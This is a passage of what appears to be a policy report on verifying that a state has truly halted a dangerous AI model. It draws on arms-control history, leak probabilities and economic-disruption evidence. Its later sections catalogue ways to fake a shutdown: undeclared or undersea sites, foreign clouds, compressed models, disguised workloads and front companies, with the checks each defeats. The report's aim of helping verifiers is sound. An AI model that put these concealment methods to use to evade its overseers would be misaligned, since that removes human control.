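The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields that they learn about through work. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission runs an anonymous reporting tool for them. But a promise to a rival to halt a model isn't EU law, so the directive would protect someone who reported a false halt only if the same conduct also broke the Act or another EU rule it covers. Its reporting channels lead to national and EU authorities, not foreign governments.

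China appears to have no comparable law for AI employees. Its market regulators reward people who report violations such as unsafe food, but those reports go to the state. Chinese criminal law punishes supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreigners, usually with five to ten years in prison, or with life in very serious cases. An American could also face prosecution under the Espionage Act for telling a foreign inspector about a classified AI system. A halt agreement would therefore have to require each government to exempt reports to the verifier from its secrecy laws.

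### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons from 1975 but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but expanded its weapons programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's leaders, later said the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. Satellites had photographed suspicious buildings but couldn't show what people were making inside.

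The question remained unsettled until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited several of its sites in 1991. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme, and Alibek moved to the United States and supplied much more detail. It took 14 years for human sources to expose a violation that satellites could not.

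### Iraq, where sources were wrong and right

Nuclear inspectors also depend on tips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency used to concentrate on declared sites, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the agency's inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and the agency now finds secret sites partly through information that national intelligence agencies choose to share.

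Information from insiders or spies can be false. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the story to the UN Security Council and attributed it to several sources. After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories. An American presidential commission concluded in 2005 that virtually all the information about the laboratories had come from Curveball, who had made it up.

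Another Iraqi source, Hussein Kamel, is more relevant to a halt. Kamel, who was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the country's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995 and told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. Investigators later found his account largely true, but it had not persuaded the American government in 2003.

A halting party's own staff could easily have the same trouble, because an employee who says a model has stopped can vouch only for the places he would have known about.

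### How accurate are estimates of hidden weapons?

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, Clymer writes that intelligence agencies have historically estimated covert assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of 15 percent. He doesn't say which estimates he means or how the errors were measured, and the figure's origin is unclear, so a verifier shouldn't use it as a margin of error for hidden chips.

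Even if the figure is right, half the estimates were off by more than the median error of 15 percent. For a country with a million AI chips, a 15 percent error is 150,000 chips, enough to run more than 9,000 copies of the halted model at the earlier illustrative figure of sixteen chips per copy. The record may also look better than it should, because nobody can calculate the error for a weapon that was never discovered.

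Individual cases can be much worse. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet nuclear stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads, about 12,000 more than Western experts generally believed. If he was right, those experts had missed more than a quarter of the stockpile. Rubin (2026) claims in *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War* that American intelligence undercounted Iran's missiles by more than 1,000, though this is an opinion piece from an advocacy group.

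But a few famous cases don't show what error is typical. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, report that American intelligence agencies don't systematically check the accuracy of their estimates, so nobody can say whether their critics are generalising unfairly from a few failures. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* found that the forecasts in ten open-source intelligence products were reasonably well calibrated. Events the analysts called likely tended to happen, but forecasting events is a different skill from counting what a government is hiding.

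For chips specifically, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China began a year before an agreement and that the United States carried out strong countermeasures competently. A reader quotes the estimate in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. The range is an 80 percent confidence interval from a model of a future agreement, not from a record of past estimates. The project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

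### How fast does the risk of a leak grow?

Suppose n people know about a violation, and each has the same chance p of revealing it to the verifier within a year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers publicly credited with building three well-known models, including GPT-4 (287 contributors, 85 of them core) and Google DeepMind's Gemini (1,254). The table uses those numbers and adds a hypothetical team of 20 that secretly runs a halted model. The values of p are assumptions.

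| People who know | Chance of a leak if p is 0.1% | Chance of a leak if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 85 | 8% | 57% |
| 287 | 25% | 94% |
| 1,254 | 71% | Over 99.9% |

A short violation is safer for the violator. If the 20 people need to keep the secret for only a month, the chance of a leak falls from 18 percent to under 2 percent, even at the higher value of p.

The chance that an insider reveals a false halt depends on how many people understand what is going on, which may be far fewer than the number employed. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* mentions that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. Most of them didn't know what they were building, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs did, and he passed details of the bomb to Soviet intelligence while the public knew nothing about it.

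The formula also fits the Soviet case badly. If only 1,000 people understood the biological weapons programme, and each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of exposing it, the chance of 14 years without a decisive leak would be less than one in a million. Each person's chance may have been much lower, but the people who knew also weren't deciding independently. They had passed the same vetting, feared the same police and had the same difficulty leaving the country, so whatever kept one of them quiet probably kept the others quiet too.

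Suppose a verifier thinks a rival's project is equally likely to be tightly controlled, with p at 0.01 percent, or lax, with p at 1.99 percent. The average p is still 1 percent. With 287 people, the chance of a leak is about 3 percent in the tightly controlled project and almost 100 percent in the lax one, so the verifier should put the overall chance at about 51 percent, not the 94 percent it would be if p were known to be 1 percent. With 1,254 people, the overall chance rises only to 56 percent. If nothing leaked, that would mostly be evidence that the project is tightly controlled or doesn't exist, and the verifier would still have to work out which.

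Leaks can also trigger one another. One employee who speaks out safely may encourage others, while an arrest may silence everyone.

### AI agents leave fewer witnesses

When AI agents take over work from staff, fewer people learn what a system is doing. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a year, replacing 180 of 200 such people with agents would cut the chance of a leak that year from 87 percent to 18 percent. Scher expects that once AI systems can do AI research well enough, a secret project will need only computing power and no human experts. A halted model is already trained, so running it takes few experts even now.

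A false halt would still involve some people, and Baker and colleagues mention leaders, data center workers and anyone who has to oversee the AI systems. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that large training runs still need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is a major obstacle to hiding one underwater, but that staff coming and going at an ordinary industrial building would attract no attention. A secret site that only runs a finished model should need less maintenance, because a broken server usually stops only one copy of the model.

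Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI systems doing engineering work could act as "AI whistleblowers". Developers would have to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would be potential witnesses.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will flood other kinds of intelligence with noise and disinformation. If so, verifiers will depend more on human sources at a time when fewer people have useful information. Those who do may be mostly technicians, who can replace a server without knowing which model it runs. They might therefore be little help in checking a halt on one named model, but would be excellent witnesses if the whole site was supposed to be off.

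## Does visible economic disruption show that a halt is real?

If a country's businesses depend on an AI system, switching it off should hurt them. Programmers would finish less work, call centres would answer more slowly, and some share prices might fall. A rival that sees this harm could reason that no government would accept it just to bluff. This evidence is attractive because much of it is public and the country doesn't have to admit inspectors.

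### What makes a signal believable

A liar can make a promise as easily as an honest party can. A costly signal is an action that others have reason to believe because of what the sender gives up or stands to lose by taking it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to send one. Leaders sink costs when they commit resources in advance, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they make backing down later more damaging to themselves, for example with a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

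*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this theory to AI. CSET argues that a pledge is credible if policymakers would suffer political, reputational or financial harm for breaking it. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET also warns that signals can confuse some audiences, and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security.

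A halt has elements of both sunk costs and tied hands. The revenue an operator loses on the first day is sunk, but losing it doesn't stop the operator from restarting on the second. A public promise to keep the systems off might tie a government's hands if someone could catch it breaking the promise and voters would mind. They might not mind if the government had secretly kept a military system running.

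Bluffing also becomes possible when a costly action benefits the state that takes it. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that mobilising troops costs money but also improves a state's chances in a war, and in his model some leaders do bluff. He wasn't writing about AI, but closing a public AI service may be similar, because it loses revenue but frees chips for secret work.

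### Why the cheat pays the same price

A signal separates honest parties from cheats only if it is worth sending for honest parties but not for cheats. If both gain equally from being believed, sending the signal has to be a greater burden for cheats. Employers can learn something about ability from a university degree, for example, if less able students find it harder to earn one.

The hypothetical case below compares an honest party with a cheat. Both close their public service, and the rival responds by halting its own system. The honest party also stops internal and military use, while the cheat secretly continues it. The numbers are invented and could be read as billions of dollars over the length of the halt.

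| | Honest party | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the public service | −10 | −10 |
| Stopping internal and military use | −6 | 0 |
| The rival halts its own system | +20 | +20 |
| Total | +4 | +10 |

The rival can see the disruption from closing the public service, but closing it costs an honest party and a cheat the same amount. They differ only in whether they also stop internal and military use, which outsiders can't easily observe. More disruption wouldn't help the rival tell them apart. If closing the service cost 15 instead of 10, the honest party would lose 1 overall and have no reason to halt, while the cheat would still gain 5.

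A penalty for getting caught is different because only the cheat faces it. If the cheat would lose 40 in trade and trust when exposed, a 15 percent chance of exposure means an average loss of 6, which cancels its advantage over the honest party. But the chance of exposure depends on inspectors, chip records and insiders, and economic disruption adds little to it.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. The ban was an accidental test of how much disruption to expect from a halt.

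Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured how Italy's ban affected programmers by using GitHub, which records the time of every action on a public project. They followed more than 8,000 users and compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria and France, which had no ban. Their preferred measure was the release, a version of a program that is ready for others to install. Among users who listed a company or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from the usual 2.4 percent.

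The fall didn't last. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect over the next three business days, and none at any point among users without an organisation or in the total number of actions on GitHub.

Meanwhile, Italians were looking for ways around the ban. Google's index of searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably lost time setting up these tools.

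The 50 percent figure calls for caution because it comes from a version of the paper that was later replaced. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 users for the later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. They found no significant overall change, except that Italian users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Programmers could also still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot.

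*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared Italy with France and Portugal over a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Using data on 88,022 GitHub users, it estimated that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent. Estimates of how this real ban affected programmers' output therefore range from no significant change to a halving, depending on the measure and the period.

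In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) estimated that the market reaction during the ban was about 9 percent worse for Italian firms more exposed to the technology than for less exposed ones. But share prices depend on what investors believe, so a convincing fake halt could move them just as much. For *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the same team tested analysts' reports for AI-written text. During the ban, Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms.

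### What later outages disrupted

Italy banned ChatGPT when it was only a few months old, and many businesses now depend on AI far more heavily. Accidental outages are further evidence.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) concludes from ChatGPT outages that a significant number of investors used ChatGPT in ways that affected the market. According to Singapore Management University, where the research began, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6 percent during eight major outages between February and August 2023. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (WashU Olin, 2025) reports that small investors' trades followed the sentiment an AI had identified, except during outages.

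The most detailed recent evidence comes from automated trading. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 technology providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when someone installs a new trading program and every trade the program makes. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67 percent of its usual level (margin of error 49 to 92 percent). Two days later it was 66 percent, and by the third day it seemed to have recovered. Wu found no detectable fall in two common kinds of trading by programs already in use.

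Much of an economy could look normal after a genuine halt, because software written with AI keeps working when the AI stops. People may also keep some of what they learned from using it. Wu cites research in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it was unavailable.

Workers can also change what they work on. METR (2026) ran an experiment that barred programmers from using AI on some of their tasks. One participant admitted leaving out tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. During a halt, programmers might postpone such tasks and do others, so their total output might hardly change at first.

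Even if every programmer relies on AI, the choice of indicator matters. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that successive AI tools had together increased commits (saved code changes) by 180 percent, but projects by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. If a halt reversed these gains completely, commits would fall by 64 percent, projects by 33 percent and releases by 23 percent. A rival that counted only releases would therefore see a drop about a third as large as one that counted commits.

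A halt on a dangerous new model might cause even less disruption, because businesses have had little time to depend on it. For example, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after it had been public for only three days. A rival waiting for economic damage would probably have seen very little, even though the public service had closed.

### What a rival could watch

Some indicators are specific to one model. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, tags the commits it makes with the model's name. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) uses almost 7.8 million of these tagged commits, collected from GitHub over 13 months. If Anthropic said it had halted a model, new tags with that model's name should stop appearing.

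Complaints are quicker to collect but harder to interpret. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites 314,996 reports about Claude on the outage tracker Downdetector in the first quarter of 2026. That number depends on how many people use Claude as well as how often it fails. Users might not bother to complain about a halt that the operator had announced in advance.

| Indicator | Expected change after a real halt | What could hide the change |
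|---|---|---|
| Public code with the model's tag | New tags stop | Users can delete tags, and private projects don't appear |
| New software releases | A fall within days | Programmers switch to a backup model |
| AI-written text in business reports | A fall | Another model writes the reports |
| Share prices of firms that rely on the system | A fall compared with other firms | The government promises subsidies, or investors expect a short halt |
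| Reports to outage trackers | A jump on the first day | The operator gives notice |
| VPN searches and foreign AI sales | A rise | The government blocks foreign services |

Backup models are probably the biggest problem with using disruption as evidence. An honest government would want to limit the damage, so it might help businesses move to an older model before the halt begins. The better it prepared, the less disruption a rival would see. A lack of disruption is therefore weak evidence of cheating unless the verifier knows that businesses had no alternative.

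Sometimes users have no other AI system to switch to. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) records a day when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at once, and thousands of users lost access or important features. A halt on all of a country's models should cause much clearer disruption than a halt on one.

Foreign providers would also reduce the disruption by serving customers who had switched. If businesses in the halting country suddenly bought far more AI services from a third country, a verifier with access to the sales figures would have some evidence that the domestic service had closed. But the same purchases could mean that the halting party had moved its own work abroad.

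Government subsidies could keep businesses open and share prices steady during a halt. Although the subsidies cost money, they are not reliable evidence that the halt is real, because a government that is cheating could pay the same subsidies to make its halt more convincing.

A verifier could use past outages to predict the effects of a halt. Wu's registry includes 96 disruptions at nine Chinese AI developers that affected programmers and lasted between one hour and a day. If new software releases in China had reliably fallen during outages of one popular model, a similar fall should follow a genuine halt of that model. The comparison would become less useful over a long halt, as people found substitutes. The verifier would also need a similar group of users who had kept their access, like the French programmers in the Italian studies, to separate the effect of the halt from holidays and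 ordinary fluctuations. Such a group might not exist if people all over the world used the halted service.

### What disruption can still test

Economic disruption is much better evidence that a rival's civilian AI services have stopped than that all its AI systems have. Suppose a verifier thinks the rival is equally likely to have stopped everything or to have closed only its public service. If disruption follows a full halt 90 percent of the time and a public closure alone 85 percent of the time, seeing disruption raises the verifier's confidence in a full halt from 50 percent to only 51 percent. If the alternative to a full halt were instead that the public service never closed, and similar disruption would then appear by chance 10 percent of the time, seeing disruption would raise that confidence from 50 to 90 percent.

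Sending a public chatbot a question is an easier test than looking for economic disruption. But a rival's banks, hospitals and tax offices may use the model under private contracts, and a foreign verifier can't easily become their customer. If work slowed at many of them on the day of the halt, and they had no backup model, that would be good evidence that they had lost access too.

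## How could a shutdown be faked, and how much could be hidden?

A party that wants to fake a shutdown can switch off the machines its rival is watching and run the model somewhere else. It can also run a version of the model too small to attract attention, or keep running the model where it is and pass it off as other work or as someone else's property. Each method gets past some checks but not others.

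| Deception | Signals it defeats | Signals that remain | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site at home | Meters, seals and inspections at declared sites | Chip records, satellite images, suppliers, insiders | Extra chips, a building, a power supply and staff who keep quiet |
| Foreign cloud or ally | Nearly every check on the halting party's own territory | Payments, the host's records and staff | Rent, and a host that could talk or copy the weights |
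| Smaller or compressed model | Satellite images, power readings, some network taps | Insiders, memory wipes, recomputation at declared sites | Some of the model's ability |
| Another kind of work | Power and heat readings, chip counts | Recomputation, network taps, implausible records | False records for every hour of work |
| Another owner | Ownership registers, customer checks | Payments, trade records, purchases that don't fit the buyer | Middlemen who may get caught |

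### Searching for an undeclared site

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find data centers as small as about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner isn't trying to hide them. The figure depends mainly on cooling equipment.

A 10-megawatt site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has to get rid of as much heat as a far larger building, so it has cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers that look out of place on a building that size. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 1-megawatt site can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt site, with about 100 H100-equivalents, fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

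Power records also become less useful as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. An international inspectorate could perhaps visit every site above 10 megawatts, but hardly every site above 0.1. Inspectors would find no AI chips at most of these sites, because more than 80 percent of the electricity data centers used in 2024 went to other kinds of computing, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite.

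The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes largely from a program written by Joshua Clymer, the safety researcher who proposed the inspection thresholds discussed earlier. He wrote it to distinguish data centers from other buildings. In its test, the program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

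Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are undetectable. A program that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

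But searching a country for a data center is harder than recognising one in a picture. If a verifier ran such a program on 500,000 large buildings and it wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, the verifier would have 5,000 false alarms to investigate in order to find perhaps one hidden site. Epoch AI's search for American data centers shows how much a search based on public sources can miss, even in a country where researchers can read building permits. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the organisation as saying that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. One hundred megawatts is ten times the limit suggested by Clymer's test.

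### When the owner tries to hide it

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think the upper end would be difficult to hide, and stress that researchers have barely studied concealment, so the range is very uncertain.

The owner can avoid the public grid by generating electricity on site, and a state may already have suitable equipment. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. One of them could run a 10-megawatt site without any utility knowing, although the site would still give off heat.

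Putting the site underground hides the building, but nearby sensors might still detect vibration from its fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten see such sensors as useful for confirming a suspicion, not for searching a whole country, and note that the owner could dampen the vibration.

Combining methods helps a verifier only if they fail for different reasons. If satellite images, power records and human sources each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a site, using all three would give a 66 percent chance. But one decision by the owner can defeat two methods at once. A site in an old mine with its own generator might not appear in either satellite images or the utility's records.

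An owner hiding a cluster still has to buy many specialised components besides chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' public statements and confidential records for deliveries to unknown sites. They also propose that inspectors compare data centers with their designs, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear facilities. This could reveal a hidden room in a declared data center, where an undeclared cluster would be hard to distinguish by its power use or heat.

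### Under the sea

A state might hide a data center on the seabed, where seawater can carry away heat without cooling towers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines whether a state could use one for a forbidden training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a run would need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 steel pods of 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Nobody has verifiably operated a fully submerged pod of that size. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers underwater off Orkney, in Scotland, for two years, but they drew only 240 kilowatts.

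The study finds power and cooling manageable, but repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable, which nobody can do in a sealed pod, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment and have to accept long delays.

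A verifier would have trouble finding an underwater data centre once it was running. In most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat so widely that the surface would warm by less than its temperature naturally varies. Transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds. A listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum, which usually means inside the other state's territorial waters.

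A verifier would have a better chance of detecting an undersea site during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that a large site needs. Satellites can track those ships and watch the shipyards that could build the pods. The study concludes that a violator would find it easier to use an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building than an undersea one.

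That conclusion is somewhat less certain for a halted model. Five of the 2-megawatt pods would hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, and running a finished model needs fewer repairs than training one. But a warehouse would still be cheaper, and technicians could walk in to make repairs.

### Running the model in another country

Sending the model abroad may be the simplest way to fake a shutdown. The halting party would copy the weights to a data center in another country and send its requests there. Inspectors could then truthfully report that every chip in its home country was off.

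Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The remaining 18 percent or so is in countries that might not have joined a halt. Chinese customers could rent some of it without necessarily raising suspicion, because American export rules generally allow them to use chips in foreign data centers. Ansari notes that export controls alone give the United States no way to detect when a restricted customer gets around them through a cloud service.

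A commercial cloud company would have records of the payments and chip-hours, and its staff might notice which customer was using them. A verifier could ask its government for help, or buy the information. An allied government would probably keep the secret better, but the halting party would have to hand a dangerous model to another state and rely on its silence for as long as the deception lasted.

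Scher and colleagues suggest that treaty members could ban non-members from renting chips in member states or using AI models there. A cheating member would instead rent chips from a non-member. To prevent that, an agreement would need to make each side responsible for its model wherever it ran, and include the countries with significant numbers of chips.

### Chips that nobody can place

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than buildings, because a state that already had 5,000 chips could probably hide a cluster of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, and that any future one would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied. If the known factories register every new chip, the search for hidden chips only has to cover those made before the agreement.

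Many chips already exist, though. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which by their rough judgement would leave about a million chips without a known owner.

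They treat that million as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. As a limit on what one state could hide, it could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the unidentified chips probably belong to many different owners, most of whom have nothing to do with a secret AI project. It could be too low because a chip with a known owner can still be in a secret building. The data centers Epoch AI has identified house only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, partly because it looked only for large sites.

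### What smuggling shows

Smuggling is the best-documented way for chips to disappear from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI's researchers made this estimate in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said were diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. They reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it for undiscovered cases. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

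The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. For the first method, Epoch AI's researchers assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, a detection rate of 80 percent implies a total of 125,000, while a rate of 10 percent implies a million. Most of the allegations are also unproven. The largest concerns $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers, but the indictment explicitly identifies only $510 million worth as having reached China.

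Trade statistics can also provide clues to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A smuggler who lies to one customs office may create a mismatch with the other's records. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, combined Southeast Asian trade data with company records and Chinese government documents. It identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

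This kind of evidence tends to arrive late. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a way to authorise chips over mobile networks, describes two people who allegedly exported chips from October 2022 to July 2025 before prosecutors charged them in August 2025. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business over servers worth more than $300 million, allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators reconstructed these shipments from payment and shipping records months or years afterwards, when a halt could already be over.

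Location checks by the chips themselves might be faster, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these checks work only after someone has installed the chips and connected them to a network. They can't reveal that chips were diverted during shipping or from a warehouse. A sophisticated owner could also manipulate the response times the checks depend on.

The financial penalties for chip smuggling don't seem large enough to stop it. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China, including $252 million from one case about chip-making equipment. Smugglers also risk prison, but a government that hides its own chips does not.

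Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary Chinese data centers that China could declare if it joined a halt, rather than in secret buildings. They mainly make the total number of chips uncertain, so an American verifier that had counted every chip China declared still couldn't tell whether the list was complete. Epoch AI's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 82,000 copies of the halted model at the illustrative sixteen chips per copy.

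### Making the model smaller

A halting party can also shrink the model so that it needs fewer chips. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of a full byte halves the memory the model takes up, so a copy might run on eight chips instead of sixteen. Those eight chips could share one server, and taps between servers would not pick up the traffic among them. The halting party could also train a much smaller model to imitate the halted one.

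A smaller model trained to imitate the halted one lacks some of its ability. If the rival fears a skill that only the full model has, a weak imitation may not matter much. But if the smaller model can still do the dangerous work, the violation becomes harder to see from outside, and inspectors have to rely more on memory wipes, recomputation and insiders. The agreement would also have to say whether the imitation counts as a descendant of the halted model, since it doesn't share the original's weights.

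Small violations will become more useful over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. More efficient methods can also reduce the computing power needed to run a model. Scher and Thiergart add that small models already run on laptops, so if one became dangerous, a verifier might have to monitor personal computers.

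The performance per watt of chips is improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 2.6 times as much computing power after two years. A violator could therefore hide more computing each year, even if satellites and electricity meters stayed as sensitive as they are now.

### Making it look like something else

The halting party could fake a shutdown without any extra buildings or chips by leaving the model running in a declared data center and calling it something else. The power, heat and chip count would all match its declaration. Only a check on the work itself, such as recomputation, could expose the false name directly. Without such access, the verifier can still judge whether the declared work is plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that implausibly claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather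 simulations. It would be more plausible to claim that the chips were serving a permitted model to ordinary customers.

A whole AI site can also pass as another kind of facility that uses similar amounts of power, such as a bitcoin mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, so a 10-megawatt load would not stand out. An inspector inside would quickly see the difference, because bitcoin machines can't run AI models, but the verifier would first need a reason to choose that site.

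Disguising the owner usually takes a front company, which has to buy or rent far more equipment than its apparent business needs. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that one buyer couldn't have stored or used the servers it was ordering. Epoch AI describes a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation.

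Avellar and Grunewald recommend comparing customers' stated plans for their chips with their usual line of business, but rate this check's effectiveness as low. They rate stricter checks on a buyer's identity and ownership as medium. Those checks are designed to screen buyers before a sale, so they wouldn't reveal that an honest buyer had later handed its data center to the government.

### What a hidden 10-megawatt site could run

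Suppose a halting party hides one site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the limit suggested by Clymer's test. At the price used earlier, about $500,000 for sixteen H100-equivalents, the chips would cost about $310 million. Their computing power would equal 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

At sixteen chips per copy, the site could hold 625 copies of a model with a trillion weights. The site's output is harder to estimate because speed depends on the model, the software and how many requests each group of chips handles at once. The earlier examples used either a cautious 60 tokens a second per chip or the 2,000 that Cankaya and colleagues assumed.

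The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its service produced 168 billion tokens of output over 24 hours in February 2025, using an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. That is about 1,070 tokens a second per chip. DeepSeek's model had 671 billion weights, so a trillion-weight model might run more slowly on the same chips, although serving software has improved since then.

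| Tokens per second per chip | Basis | Output of 10,000 chips in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Cautious assumption in earlier examples | 52 billion tokens |
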